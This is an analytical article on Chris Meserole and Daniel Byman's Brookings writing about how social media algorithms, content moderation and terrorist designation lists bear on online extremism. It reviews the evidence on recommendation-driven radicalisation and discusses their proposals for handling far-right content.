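# Chris Meserole and Daniel Byman's Brookings work on technology, extremism and terrorism

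## The authors, the institutions and the attacks they responded to

Between 2017 and 2023 Chris Meserole, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, wrote about how digital technology affects extremism and terrorism. He wrote some of this work alone and some with Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar who then worked at both Brookings and Georgetown University. On his own, Meserole argued that social media feeds which favour posts with many early reactions help false and inflammatory claims spread faster than accurate ones. With Byman, he argued that platforms rely on government lists of terrorist groups that leave out nearly all of the far right, and that companies which had learned to suppress jihadist material could do the same to white supremacist material. Meserole also expected artificial intelligence to strengthen insurgents in weak states and make it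 harder for them to operate everywhere else. In 2023 the two men and other authors wrote about deepfakes, which are realistic fake audio, video, images or text made with machine learning.

### The authors

Meserole earned a bachelor's degree from Harvard in 2002 and two degrees in divinity and theology from Yale by 2010. In 2017 he completed a doctorate at the University of Maryland in comparative politics and political methodology, the branch of political science that deals with statistics and research design. His April 2020 CV on the Brookings website lists methods including Bayesian inference, network analysis and "nonparametric" machine learning, in which the analyst does not fix the shape of a relationship before looking at the data.

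Meserole arrived at Brookings as a pre-doctoral fellow in 2015 and became a fellow in its Foreign Policy program in 2017. In 2019 he also became deputy director of Brookings' Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, which dates from 2018 according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*. A later CV on the Brookings site, dated January 2021, gives his title from 2020 as director of research and policy. He then directed the whole initiative. Brookings' page on him, *Chris Meserole*, confirms that title but gives no dates. In October 2023 he became head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, as OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) announced.

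Byman, the more senior of the two, had worked as a Middle East analyst for the US government and directed research at a Middle East centre of the RAND Corporation. From 2002 to 2004 he served on the staffs of the 9/11 Commission and the congressional inquiry into the same attacks. Georgetown University's *Daniel Byman* lists nine books, most of them on terrorism and war, and a term as vice dean from 2015 to 2020. According to Brookings' *Daniel L. Byman*, he was a senior fellow in its Center for Middle East Policy and had earlier been the center's research director. In the summer of 2023 he moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, where he now directs the program on warfare, irregular threats and terrorism. CSIS (2023) announced the appointment on 28 June.

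### The works

The main works, with their authors, are these:

- **September 2017.** Meserole alone wrote *Terrorism in the smartphone era, 16 years after 9/11*, a short essay for Brookings.
- **2018.** Meserole alone wrote *How misinformation spreads on social media*, which first appeared on Lawfare, a website about national security and law, and then at Brookings.
- **July 2018.** Meserole, in *Wars of None* (2018), reviewed two books on technology and war, again for Lawfare. His CVs date the piece to June.
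- **July 2019.** Meserole and Byman, in *Terrorist Definitions and Designations Lists* (2019), advised technology companies on whose definitions and lists to trust. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the paper.
- **August 2019.** Byman and Meserole wrote *How Big Tech Can Fight White Supremacist Terrorism* for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*.
- **July 2021.** A working group that Meserole co-facilitated produced GIFCT's *Content-Sharing Algorithms, Processes, and Positive Interventions Working Group* (2021). GIFCT is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body.
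- **2022.** Thorley, Llanso and Meserole, in *Methodologies to Evaluate Content Sharing Algorithms & Processes* (2022), continued that work. Tom Thorley, then GIFCT's director of technology, led the report.
- **2023.** Byman and Meserole wrote *Deepfakes and International Conflict* for Brookings with Chongyang Gao and V.S. Subrahmanian.

Meserole and Byman are both named on the title page of the RUSI paper, *Terrorist Definitions and Designations Lists*, but a research network that reposted it in January 2020 named only Meserole on its web page for the paper. Byman did not co-write the work on algorithms.

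Nearly all of this is policy advice or commentary. *Wars of None* is a book review, and the 2017 essay relies on other people's reporting and research. Only two of the pieces use original data. For the misinformation essay, Meserole tracked reactions to two tweets that a Canadian journalist posted after the 2018 Toronto van attack, and he put his data and code online. For the RUSI paper, he and Byman compared the official terrorist lists of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Both analyses are small and mainly involve counting, without the more advanced statistics in Meserole's CV. This is normal for think-tank writing, but it means that most of these arguments have to be tested against other researchers' studies.

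### The attacks and the response

When Meserole began to publish on the subject, the pressing case was the Islamic State, the jihadist group that overran parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014. Its supporters flooded social media with videos and graphics designed to go viral. In the 2017 essay, Meserole credited this campaign with making the group the preferred "brand" among jihadist organisers around the world. Phones helped organisers carry out attacks as well as recruit. Strong encryption had existed for years, but apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram managed users' keys for them, so organisers could direct an attack from far away, occasionally in real time, with less fear of interception.

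The attacks themselves needed little technology. Meserole pointed out that a plot with a knife or a van is harder to detect than one with a bomb, and that police can no longer rank suspects by their training. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Age of Selfie Jihad* describes a June 2016 attack that combined a crude weapon with a new medium. Larossi Abballa stabbed a police official and the official's wife to death in their home near Paris, left their small child unharmed, and then turned to a smartphone.

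Since 2014, Facebook and other companies had been trying to block Islamic State material in advance and remove the group's users, while also reassuring defenders of free speech. Byman and Meserole explain that the companies managed both because the US government had formally designated the Islamic State a terrorist organisation, which gave them a legal reason to act. There was no equivalent designation list for domestic American groups. *Crossroads Counter Terrorism and the Internet* (2019) notes that banks and airlines had long done counterterrorism work for governments. Social media companies were a new kind of private participant, and they built their operations both separately and together.

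In 2017, Google, Facebook and other large companies created the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) to share information about suspected terrorist activity and to stop dangerous material from moving to another platform after one had removed it. By 2019, its members were Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter.

The far right then used the same tools. On 15 March 2019 Brenton Tarrant posted a manifesto on 8chan, an online forum popular with white nationalists, and murdered 51 worshippers at a mosque and an Islamic centre in Christchurch, New Zealand. He broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Although the company tried to block the recording, users uploaded it there more than a million times, often in altered form.

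On 3 August Patrick Crusius posted a 2,300-word anti-immigrant manifesto on the same forum and opened fire in a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. The attack killed 23 people, including a wounded man who died in 2020. A week after El Paso, a young Norwegian who had praised both killers online attacked a mosque outside Oslo. Byman and Meserole thought these attacks followed a script, which they traced to Anders Breivik's murder of 77 people in Norway in 2011. In this script, the attacker publishes a statement of loyalty to the movement, kills in a way that sympathisers can share and celebrate, and gives the next attacker a model to follow.

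Internet providers in New Zealand and Australia cut off access to 8chan and other sites that carried the Christchurch footage, and after El Paso, Cloudflare withdrew the protection that helped keep 8chan online, as Byman recounts in *Content Moderation Tools to Stop Extremism* (2022). President Trump blamed the internet and called technology companies to a White House meeting on 9 August. Two days before the meeting, Geltzer, Kornbluh and Rasmussen (2019), in *Tech Companies Must Fight White Supremacy, Regardless of Political Dangers*, pressed the companies to act, so Byman and Meserole were joining an existing debate when they published their essay on 15 August.

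The main diplomatic response was the Christchurch Call, which New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, launched with France and a group of technology companies on 15 May 2019. Its signatories promised to "eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online". The industry abbreviates this kind of content to TVEC and uses the term for material that promotes or supports terrorism or violent extremism. Byman and Meserole called the pledge an admirable start but "short on specifics".

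### How moderation works

Content moderation covers all of a platform's decisions to remove, restrict, label or leave up what its users post. Much of it begins with software. When someone uploads a copy of the Christchurch video, for example, the platform's software computes a hash, a short string of characters that identifies the file, and compares it with hashes of material that reviewers have already judged. If it finds a match, the platform can block the upload before anyone sees it. Companies can share hashes without sharing the videos, and GIFCT keeps a shared hash database for this purpose. Facebook hashed the original Christchurch video so that it and other companies could find copies.

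Hashing is weakest at catching altered copies. With the simplest kind of hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. Platforms therefore also use hashes based on how an image looks, and they treat a near match as a match. A user can still evade these by cropping or re-editing the video heavily enough. In August 2019 Facebook released a free image-matching algorithm for smaller companies, most of which could not have built one.

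Hashing also can't detect material that no one has seen before. To find it, companies train machine-learning models on earlier moderation decisions. The models score each new post, and depending on the score, the platform may remove it or send it to a moderator. Users report posts too. Most moderators are contractors. Byman and Meserole write that in 2019 Facebook had more than 15,000 moderators and over 200 in-house terrorism analysts for well over two billion users. That is roughly one moderator for every 130,000 users. In Myanmar, the company had too few moderators who could read Burmese.

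Platforms use human reviewers because meaning depends on context. Byman notes that a picture of a noose may be a threat or a condemnation of lynching, and a clip from a terrorist's video may be part of a news report. Activists in Syria and Tunisia have complained that Facebook deleted their records of government abuses. Reviewers also disagree with one another. A platform that makes 100 million decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong makes a million mistakes a day. Removing an attack video achieves little once copies are everywhere, so companies are under pressure to act within minutes, which pushes them back towards automation.

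Instead of removing a post, a platform can show it to fewer people or try to shape the conversation around it. Reducing a post's reach depends on the recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses what to show each user when they haven't searched for anything.

### Funding and advisory ties

The technology companies were the audience for much of this work, and they also supported some of it. The RUSI paper on terrorist lists was the seventh in a series from the Global Research Network on Terrorism and Technology, a consortium of think tanks and universities led by RUSI. RUSI's *New Research Network Launched to Understand Latest Trends in Online Terrorist Propaganda* names Brookings as a partner and GIFCT as the network's supporter. RUSI's *New Partnership with the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* describes the work as done "on behalf of" GIFCT. The network held its first conference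 at Brookings on 15 May 2019, the day the Christchurch Call was launched. The event page, Brookings' *Global Research Network on Terrorism and Technology*, discloses GIFCT's support, as does the closing page of the terrorist lists paper. GIFCT's *Global Research Network on Terrorism and Technology* describes the network as the first phase of the forum's own academic programme and credits it with 13 papers and two conferences.

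None of this makes the paper's findings suspect. Meserole and Byman published their comparison of the five countries' lists, so anyone can repeat the count. If the funding mattered, it probably affected the choice of question more than the findings. Meserole and Byman assume that private companies will decide who is a terrorist, and they examine how companies can do it better.

Meserole's CVs list him as part of the Christchurch Call's advisory network from 2019, the year he and Byman complained that the Call was vague. They also list him as co-facilitator, from 2020, of the GIFCT working group on algorithms, which included people from governments, companies and civil society. In 2022 he opened the session on algorithmic transparency at the Call's leadership summit, according to the Frontier Model Forum. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (2022), a report from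 GPAI, an international partnership on AI policy, thanked him as an invited specialist, alongside New Zealand officials and members of a GIFCT project.

The circle of people involved was small. Erin Saltman was a policy manager at Facebook when speaking for GIFCT at the research network's launch. By 2022 Saltman was GIFCT's director of programming and wrote the introduction to the volume containing the report by Thorley, Llanso and Meserole (GIFCT 2022). Byman's 2022 paper on moderation thanks Meserole for comments on a draft and discloses that Byman consults for Google.

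## How feeds and recommendations may spread extremist content

### The feedback loop

Meserole described how feeds spread false claims in a 2018 Brookings essay on misinformation. Until 2015, he wrote, Twitter showed the newest posts first. It then began to rank them by "relevance", and by 2017 it was doing so with a deep learning model, a kind of software that finds its own patterns in large amounts of data. The model had learned from Twitter's records that people tend to stay longer when they see posts that others have already reacted to.

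Meserole wrote that, at its worst, the cycle between users' reactions and ranking software makes social media "a kind of confirmation bias machine". When someone posts an inflammatory claim, a few followers react quickly because it fits a grievance or belief they already hold. The software treats those reactions as a sign of relevance and shows the post to more users. Some of them share the same biases and react too, so the post reaches a still larger group. A duller post gets few early reactions and little further exposure.

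An invented example shows how much the reaction rate matters. Suppose 1,000 people initially see a post, and every reaction brings 30 new views. If 5% of viewers react, each view leads to 1.5 more (0.05 × 30), so five rounds bring 1,000, 1,500, 2,250, 3,375 and about 5,060 views, or roughly 13,200 in all. If only 1% react, each view leads to 0.3 more, so the rounds bring 1,000, 300, 90, 27 and about 8 views, or roughly 1,400 in all. A reaction rate five times higher therefore produces about nine times as many views, and the gap will keep growing because the second post has nearly stopped spreading. In this example, views increase from round to round only if more than one in 30 viewers react. Real audiences run out, and real feeds don't award a fixed number of views per reaction, so the example illustrates only the general pattern.

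### The Toronto tweets

Meserole's evidence came from two eyewitness accounts tweeted by Natasha Fatah, a journalist at the Canadian broadcaster CBC, in the confusion after the Toronto van attack. One wrongly described the attacker as "angry" and "Middle Eastern", and the other correctly described him as white. Meserole called this a natural experiment of sorts, because the same person had posted a false and a true claim about the same event at nearly the same time. By contrast, when a false tweet by President Trump goes viral, the cause may be his fame or the political subject.

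In roughly the first five hours after the attack, the false tweet drew far more reactions than the accurate one, and it still had more after 24 hours.

Meserole conceded that the tweets were "by no means definitive", and the comparison is weak. It uses only one pair of tweets, which were worded differently, and the false one came first, when people were desperate for any news. Meserole could count reactions, but he couldn't see the algorithm or how many people Twitter had shown each tweet to. Reactions can also climb steeply without a ranking algorithm, since even in a purely chronological feed each retweet carries a post to new people who may retweet it. The Toronto case therefore fits Meserole's account but doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of ordinary sharing.

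Researchers can now examine part of what Meserole had to infer, because Twitter (now X) published much of its ranking code in March 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the ranking system and ran it on posts about the 2024 US election. X's software predicts how likely a user is to like, retweet or reply to each post, then adds up the predictions using fixed weights. In the 2023 code, the weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. Because the score is a sum, enough expected likes and retweets can make up for a lack of expected replies.

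This helps posts that link to unreliable news sites. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the replies, retweets and quotes on posts linking to unreliable sites, compared with 46% on posts linking to mainstream news. Li and Gao then tried a formula that penalizes any post predicted to draw few replies or quotes. In their simulation, it cut the unreliable posts' share of exposure by up to about 8%, while changing the weights alone usually made matters worse.

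That supports one step in Meserole's argument, that quick reactions increase a post's exposure. But on the real platform, posts linking to unreliable sites received on average only about a third as many views as posts linking to mainstream ones. The advantage is therefore relative to a different formula and does not mean that falsehoods get more exposure overall. The simulation also fixes each post's exposure when the software scores it, so reactions cannot increase it further and the feedback loop remains untested.

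Meserole's remedies mostly left the ranking formula alone. He suggested that during an attack Twitter could promote police and government accounts, or warn users above search results and trending topics that early eyewitness reports are unreliable. Once the police had named the attacker, he thought Twitter should have restricted the visibility of Fatah's false tweet and similar posts in search and in "While You Were Away", a feature that showed users posts they had missed. More than ten days after the attack, when Meserole searched for the attacker's name, the top two results still blamed a Muslim. He proposed either an editorial team to clean up trending searches or a button for users to report misinformation, and admitted that neither was perfect. He also put much of the blame on people, including Fatah, who had not corroborated the witness's account even though the witness had said he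 could not confirm it.

These ideas make sense when the police can settle a disputed fact within hours. They would do less against extremist propaganda, much of which makes no claims that anyone could check.

### The 2021 review of the evidence

Meserole co-facilitated a GIFCT working group that addressed extremist content directly. The other co-facilitators came from the New Zealand government and Google, which owns YouTube. Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter also took part, so the companies whose algorithms were in question helped write the group's report.

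The group described three kinds of algorithm and how extremists might exploit them:

- **Search algorithms** answer a query, so they have a strong signal of what the user wants. They are vulnerable when a news event sends many people looking for a term that few pages mention, because extremists can fill the gap with their own material.
- **Recommendation algorithms** usually work from a user's past behaviour, though some simply promote whatever is suddenly popular. A group can attach its posts to a popular topic, as the Islamic State did with World Cup hashtags in 2014.
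- **Advertising algorithms** match advertisers with users by interest and demographic group. Where moderation fails, a movement could use them to sell branded clothing, which brings in money and spreads its name.

Platforms remove the terrorist material they find, so the group thought borderline content was the harder problem. This is content that comes close to breaking a platform's rules without doing so.

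Members of the group then reviewed 11 studies from 2013 to 2021. Eight suggested that algorithms can amplify extremist content, meaning that they show it to more people than would otherwise see it. These eight were very different kinds of study, so the majority is weaker evidence than it appears. One researcher opened a new Twitter account, followed prominent jihadists and noted whom Twitter suggested next. Another team compared the most popular posts on a pro-Trump Reddit forum with a random sample, but the difference reflects the forum's voters at least as much as Reddit's software. Four of the eight examined YouTube's recommendations.

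Other studies found little or no amplification. The study by Reed and colleagues counted on both sides because its results differed by platform. Only two of the 11 studies were experiments that allowed for personalization, the tailoring of results to each user. Nine examined the supply of extremist content, so they could not show what extremists consume. Most also predated or coincided with YouTube's changes in 2019, when the company began to recommend borderline content less often.

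In public debate about algorithms, people often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that algorithms show people extremist content, that people watch it because of the algorithms, and that watching it leads some of them to violence.

### Whether algorithms surface extremist content

*Radical Filter Bubbles* (Reed, Whittaker and colleagues, 2019) reports the best experiment in the review on this point. The research network that published Meserole and Byman's paper on terrorist lists also funded this work. The team later published a peer-reviewed version, *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (Whittaker, Looney and colleagues, 2021).

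They created three identical YouTube accounts and subscribed each to ten far-right channels and ten apolitical ones, such as sport and weather channels. For a week the accounts only loaded the home page. Then one account watched mostly far-right videos, another watched mostly apolitical videos, and the third still watched almost nothing. Two researchers graded the recommended videos and counted a video as extreme if it justified or glorified violence or treated a group as less than human.

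The account that watched mostly far-right videos became twice as likely to receive extreme videos and 1.39 times as likely to receive radical ones. YouTube also placed extreme videos higher on that account's page, at a median rank of 5, compared with 10 for moderate videos. A similar test on Reddit found no significant effect. On Gab, a lightly moderated network popular with the far right, the researchers compared ranked timelines with a chronological one and found no promotion of extreme posts, though technical problems limited them to five sessions.

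This is good evidence that personalization on YouTube could bring up more extreme material in early 2019, but the study was small, with one account per condition and 85 extreme videos in total. Every account already subscribed to ten far-right channels, so Whittaker and colleagues showed what YouTube did for someone who followed the far right. They did not show whether it would introduce newcomers to far-right content.

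Research on real users supports the same conclusion. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded what Americans watched in the second half of 2020 and what YouTube recommended to them. Beside videos from extremist channels, 41% of recommendations led to other extremist channels. Such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news and other ordinary videos.

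More recent audits cover other platforms and broader kinds of content. According to Li and Gao, researchers have found that X's feed favours emotionally charged and toxic posts and amplifies divisive material that users say they don't want. Audit results can quickly become outdated, since a company may change its algorithm before anyone can repeat the test. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites an earlier re-examination of TikTok audits whose title refers to "Poor Reproducibility and Short-term Validity of Findings".

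### Whether people watch because of recommendations

A recommendation has little effect if nobody follows it, or if the person would have found the video anyway. To study this, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, whose work is among the 11 studies in the GIFCT review, examined four years of browsing records from a representative sample of web users. They found that people reached far-right videos on YouTube by many routes, only a fraction of which involved recommendations. People did not move towards more extreme videos as a session went on. According to Chen and colleagues, 36–41% of views of what they call alternative and extreme videos came from outside YouTube, and 36–39% followed another YouTube video.

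Chen and colleagues studied YouTube viewing with a browser extension, which 1,181 people agreed to install. Unlike browsing records, the extension captured which recommendations YouTube offered and which channels each person subscribed to. Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of all participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views. Many of those who watched extremist channels had expressed strong hostility to women in a survey two years earlier.

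The team also defined a "rabbit hole" as following a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel than the one being watched, without subscribing to any channel of that more extreme type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits and to 3% of participants. The share of participants falls to 1% if only moves to extremist channels are counted, excluding moves to milder "alternative" ones.

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a 2024 review in *Nature*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues similarly concluded that average exposure to harmful content in general is low and that a small fringe with strong motives seeks it out. The review shares authors with both YouTube studies, so it is not an independent check on them.

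*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) goes too far in describing account-level data as overturning the claim that YouTube's algorithm drives radicalization. Chen and colleagues collected their data after YouTube's 2019 changes, and they point out that susceptible people may already have been radicalized by then. They also call their rabbit-hole figure a lower bound. Subscription data don't show how people first found a channel, which may have been through an earlier recommendation. Even 1% of YouTube's audience is a lot of people. Still, the evidence makes it hard to argue that YouTube was pulling large numbers of uninterested viewers towards extremism in 2020.

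### Whether watching leads to violence

The evidence is thinnest on feeds and recommendations. The GIFCT review included interviews with 44 people about their media use during Islamist radicalization. Some said that platforms' recommendations had led them from a basic interest in the ideology to radical propaganda. These accounts show that this happens but not how often, because the interviewers did not speak to people who saw the same propaganda and lost interest.

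Wolfowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the interactive effects of the filter bubble and the echo chamber*, ran an experiment with 96 people who were new to Twitter. One group suppressed Twitter's personalization and the other accepted all its automatic suggestions. The researchers then mapped each person's network and asked whether suicide bombings could be justified. Personalization had no direct effect on the answers, but it appeared to change the effect of a person's network. Higher scores on two measures of how closed or clustered the network was were associated with less support for suicide bombing in the group that suppressed personalization and more support in the group that accepted the suggestions. The sample is small for detecting this kind of interaction, and agreeing with a statement about suicide bombing is very different from taking part in one.

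Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, followed people for longer. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking, for instance, whether they would support a group that shared their views on abortion if it sometimes used violence. They compared the YouTube histories of 52 people whose support for illegal or violent action had grown unusually fast with those of 286 people whose views had changed about as much as average. The 52 had watched videos with 13% more grievance language and about 7% more anger.

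The direction of causation is unclear, since people who are growing angrier may choose angrier videos. Between the first and last quarters of the year, exposure to angry language fell by 31% among the 52 but rose by 11% in the comparison group, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that exposure builds up over time. Chandio and Nithyanand also scored each person on whichever of two issues had shifted more, so some of the apparent change may be noise.

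Large experiments on ordinary political attitudes are another reason for caution. Li and Gao note that when researchers reduced the amount of like-minded content in Facebook users' feeds during the 2020 US election, the users' attitudes did not measurably change. This is some evidence against strong effects on most people, but little evidence either way about the rare person who might turn violent, and none of these studies measured violent acts.

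### Better methods and access to data

Meserole and the working group faced the same obstacle. Outsiders could see what an algorithm produced but could not vary the algorithm itself. The follow-up report by Thorley, Llanso and Meserole addressed how to overcome this. Saltman (2022) explains in *Introducing 2022 GIFCT Working Group Outputs* that the first year's work identified the types of algorithm that caused concern, and the second year's examined how to study them. Thorley and colleagues listed 31 research questions and worked through a method for each of three.

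To learn which users are most likely to receive borderline content, they proposed that researchers run fake accounts, as Reed and colleagues did, but on a larger scale and with the platform's permission. An account might follow a well-known conservative or liberal commentator while researchers record what the platform shows it next. They rated the ethical risk as minimal, especially if the accounts ran inside a simulated copy of the platform. But a realistic copy is expensive, and fake users may not behave like real ones.

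They proposed bringing outside researchers into the companies to learn how recommendations affect attitudes to terrorist content. Platforms already run randomized trials that give users different versions of a feed, and researchers could add measures such as how often each group searches for borderline material. They modelled the proposal on a study by Huszár and colleagues, which compared Twitter users with and without the ranking algorithm. The study found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries, as *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* summarises it, though an individual politician's party made no significant difference. Of the three designs, this one could best establish cause. It also raised the hardest question about consent, because users would not know they were part of a study of extremism, and the data might reveal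 crimes.

The report proposed that companies release far more detailed data, some of it raw but anonymized, to show how widely platforms recommend harmful posts before moderators act on them. The working group judged the privacy risks too high and saw "no viable route" to the full plan.

The report's advice was also more cautious than Meserole's had been in 2018, when he recommended changes to Twitter based on two tweets. Thorley and colleagues thought it premature to introduce measures against radicalization by recommendation without a solid understanding of its causes. This is reasonable for sweeping changes, but the companies held most of the data needed for that understanding, so waiting for evidence would have largely let them determine the timing.

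European law has since reduced that control. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives qualifying researchers access to data that is already public on the largest platforms and search engines. They can also obtain non-public data with a regulator's approval, according to European Commission guidance (2025). The Commission published the detailed rules for non-public data on 2 July 2025, and they took effect on 29 October (European Commission, 2025). The rules cover information on how recommendation systems work, according to Agence Europe's *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025).

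National regulators were assessing the first applications by February 2026, according to *EU's platform data-access system enters crucial test phase* (Brandstätter, 2026). The European Commission (2026) said they had received 49 by 19 May, mostly for data from social media companies, on risks that include the spread of illegal content. Such data could show how often platforms recommend extremist posts and to whom. Researchers would still need an experiment to show how those recommendations affect people, and they will probably still need the companies' cooperation to run one.

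## Deciding who is a terrorist and what platforms should remove

Before a platform can remove terrorist material, someone has to decide who counts as a terrorist. In their 2019 paper for RUSI, Meserole and Byman argued that few technology companies can do this themselves. A start-up may gain tens of millions of users long before it makes a profit. Instagram, for example, had 30 million users and 13 employees when it sold for $1 billion. By the time such a company can afford a terrorism expert, terrorists may already be using its service.

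Some companies decide case by case what to remove. After the white nationalist violence in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, "woke up one morning and decided" to take the Daily Stormer, a white nationalist site, offline. Other companies borrow a definition of terrorism or a list of designated terrorists from a government, university or campaign group. Meserole and Byman preferred borrowing because it is less arbitrary, but they warned that a company without experts will not notice the biases in the list it borrows.

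### Defining a terrorist

Countries have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, partly because they disagree about liberation movements. Meserole and Byman took five criteria from what experts and institutions in liberal democracies mostly accept. The Christchurch attacker meets all five:

- **Violence.** A terrorist uses or threatens violence. If the attacker had only published his manifesto, he would have been an extremist.
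- **Non-state actor.** He acted for no government. If soldiers had killed the worshippers on orders, it would have been a war crime.
- **Non-combatant targets.** He deliberately killed civilians. A rebel group that attacks only soldiers is an insurgent group.
- **Psychological effect.** By broadcasting the killings, he tried to affect far more people than his victims. Most criminals have no such aim.
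- **Motivation.** He killed for a political cause. A drug cartel may also terrorise civilians, but it does so for profit.

Meserole and Byman then adapted Facebook's definition of a terrorist entity, changing "organization" to "actor" so that it also covers people who act alone. Their second criterion also led them to criticise the US for designating Iran's Revolutionary Guard, part of a state's military, as a terrorist group in 2019. Sterman, Salyk-Virk and colleagues (2023) recount in *An Assessment of Variation in National Processes* that Iran responded with a law labelling American forces in the Middle East as terrorists.

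### Testing the lists

A global company needs a list that passes three tests. It should be unbiased, so that every group that fits the definition is equally likely to appear. It should cover the whole world, and its compilers should update it in near real time. Meserole and Byman found that no type of list passed all three:

| Who compiles the list | Unbiased | Global | Near real time |
|---|---|---|---|
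| Academics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Civil society | No | No | Yes |
| Governments | No | Yes | No |

The most detailed academic dataset came out in 2019, but its data ended in 2016. Civil society groups such as the Anti-Defamation League track attacks quickly, but mostly in one country, and they also list people who use extremist rhetoric without calling for violence. Governments have more money and secret intelligence, but authoritarian ones list their critics as terrorists. China, for example, has designated the World Uighur Congress, an exile organisation.

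The table's scores are rough. It marks government lists as global, but according to a footnote in the same paper, the ones that Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube use are "insufficient for global coverage".

### The five-country comparison

Meserole and Byman then compared the organisations that the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had designated as terrorist. These countries share intelligence and define terrorism in similar ways, so unbiased lists should look much alike. But nearly half of all the groups appeared on only one list, and just 11 appeared on all five. New Zealand lists six of those 11 only because it adopts UN listings. The other five are Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), al-Shabaab and the Islamic State's branch in Sinai.

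Only three far-right groups appeared on any of the lists, and Canada had added two of them the month before. Meserole and Byman saw this as bias, because they expected the number of listed groups to be roughly proportionate to each ideology's violence. But far-right attackers often act alone, so they can kill many people without belonging to a group that could be listed. The comparison left out individuals, even though Meserole and Byman's definition includes them.

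Countries may also have good reasons to list different groups. According to Sterman and colleagues, the Netherlands considers all of Hezbollah a terrorist organization but leaves it off its national sanctions list because the group has too little presence in the country.

Facebook's bans are better evidence that governments had overlooked far-right groups. In 2021 the company said it had banned more than 250 white supremacist groups, according to The Intercept's *Facebook's Secret Blacklist of "Dangerous Individuals and Organizations"*. The UN, the EU and five national governments had together designated 13. The figures aren't strictly comparable because Facebook counted hate groups as well as terrorist ones, but lone attackers can hardly explain the whole gap.

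Meserole and Byman also argued that diplomacy affects who gets listed. The US renewed its designation of the PKK while negotiating with Turkey, the group's main enemy, over a missile sale and other matters. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove that the negotiations led to the renewal. Meserole and Byman agreed that the PKK belonged on the list.

### A shared database

Meserole and Byman proposed a single database of possible terrorist entities, which companies, governments, academics and civil society would build together. Users could apply different criteria to the same records. One company might want every group that has attacked civilians, while another might leave out those that have since disarmed. Meserole and Byman estimated that the research team could cost up to several million dollars a year. The winning bid for a US government grant to run a global terrorism database had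 a budget of more than $10 million.

Even a database that researchers update constantly would have missed the Christchurch attacker, who was unknown to the police. It could have helped only afterwards, by giving companies grounds to remove his video and posts praising him. New Zealand later designated him a terrorist, which signalled to companies that they could take stronger action, according to GIFCT's *Risk Mitigation in Applying Government Terrorist Designation Lists*.

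Two days after the El Paso attack, Byman (2019) proposed in *How to Create a Terrorism Designation Process Useful to Technology Companies* that a fairly neutral democracy such as Norway, New Zealand or Denmark start the process by convening a working group with GIFCT. Large companies and foundations would pay for it, and governments would not fund it directly once it was running.

Byman wanted the group to keep several lists. Companies might ban undisputed terrorists such as al-Qaeda altogether. For organisations that also have a social or political role, such as Hamas, they might remove military propaganda but leave up a Gaza hospital's website. A third list would cover organisations whose "actions and rhetoric often cross the line", and companies might restrict those organisations' users. Members of the group could record their disagreements, and an organisation that changed its behaviour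 for long enough could move to another list or come off the lists entirely.

This is more realistic than a single blacklist, but the third list depends partly on judging rhetoric, which the RUSI definition was meant to avoid. Byman also expected critics to shame companies that were too strict or too lenient, so using the lists would be less voluntary than it seemed. A process that GIFCT helped convene and large companies helped fund also might not look independent of the industry.

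In *Crossroads*, Brian Fishman, who then led Facebook's work against terrorist and hate organisations, described the same choice from inside a company. He noted that international lists change slowly and tend to include only the most prominent groups. National lists cover more groups, but a company that trusts only lists from democracies must decide which countries are democratic. A company that makes its own list can resist governments that want to silence peaceful opponents, but it needs analysts and takes on a role that traditionally belongs to governments.

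Fishman did not recommend any of these over the others, and showed that a company with a list still has many decisions to make, such as whether users may praise a listed group for negotiating a ceasefire or helping after a disaster.

### The proposals to companies

In their August 2019 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Byman and Meserole recommended how companies should handle extremist content, starting with a proposal to "treat all hateful ideologies the same". They argued that white supremacist content was technically and morally no different from jihadist content, and that companies had held back from treating the two alike because they feared a backlash from conservatives.

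This conflicts with the RUSI paper, which defined terrorism by violence so that companies would not have to judge beliefs. A platform can also ban hate speech, but it needs a separate rule and justification for doing so. The technical claim is also too strong. Fishman explained that the Islamic State produced large amounts of official, branded propaganda. White supremacists often rely on informal material, which is harder to identify.

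Tech Against Terrorism's *Who Designates Terrorism?* (2023) reports that when the organisation alerted platforms to terrorist material, they removed 94% of the Islamist content but only 50% of the far-right content. Tech Against Terrorism had already found the material, so the gap must come from how companies responded rather than from problems with detection. The alerts covered only content from designated groups, so a listing somewhere was not enough to make platforms act. Tech Against Terrorism partly blames the small number of far-right listings and the lack of agreement between countries about them.

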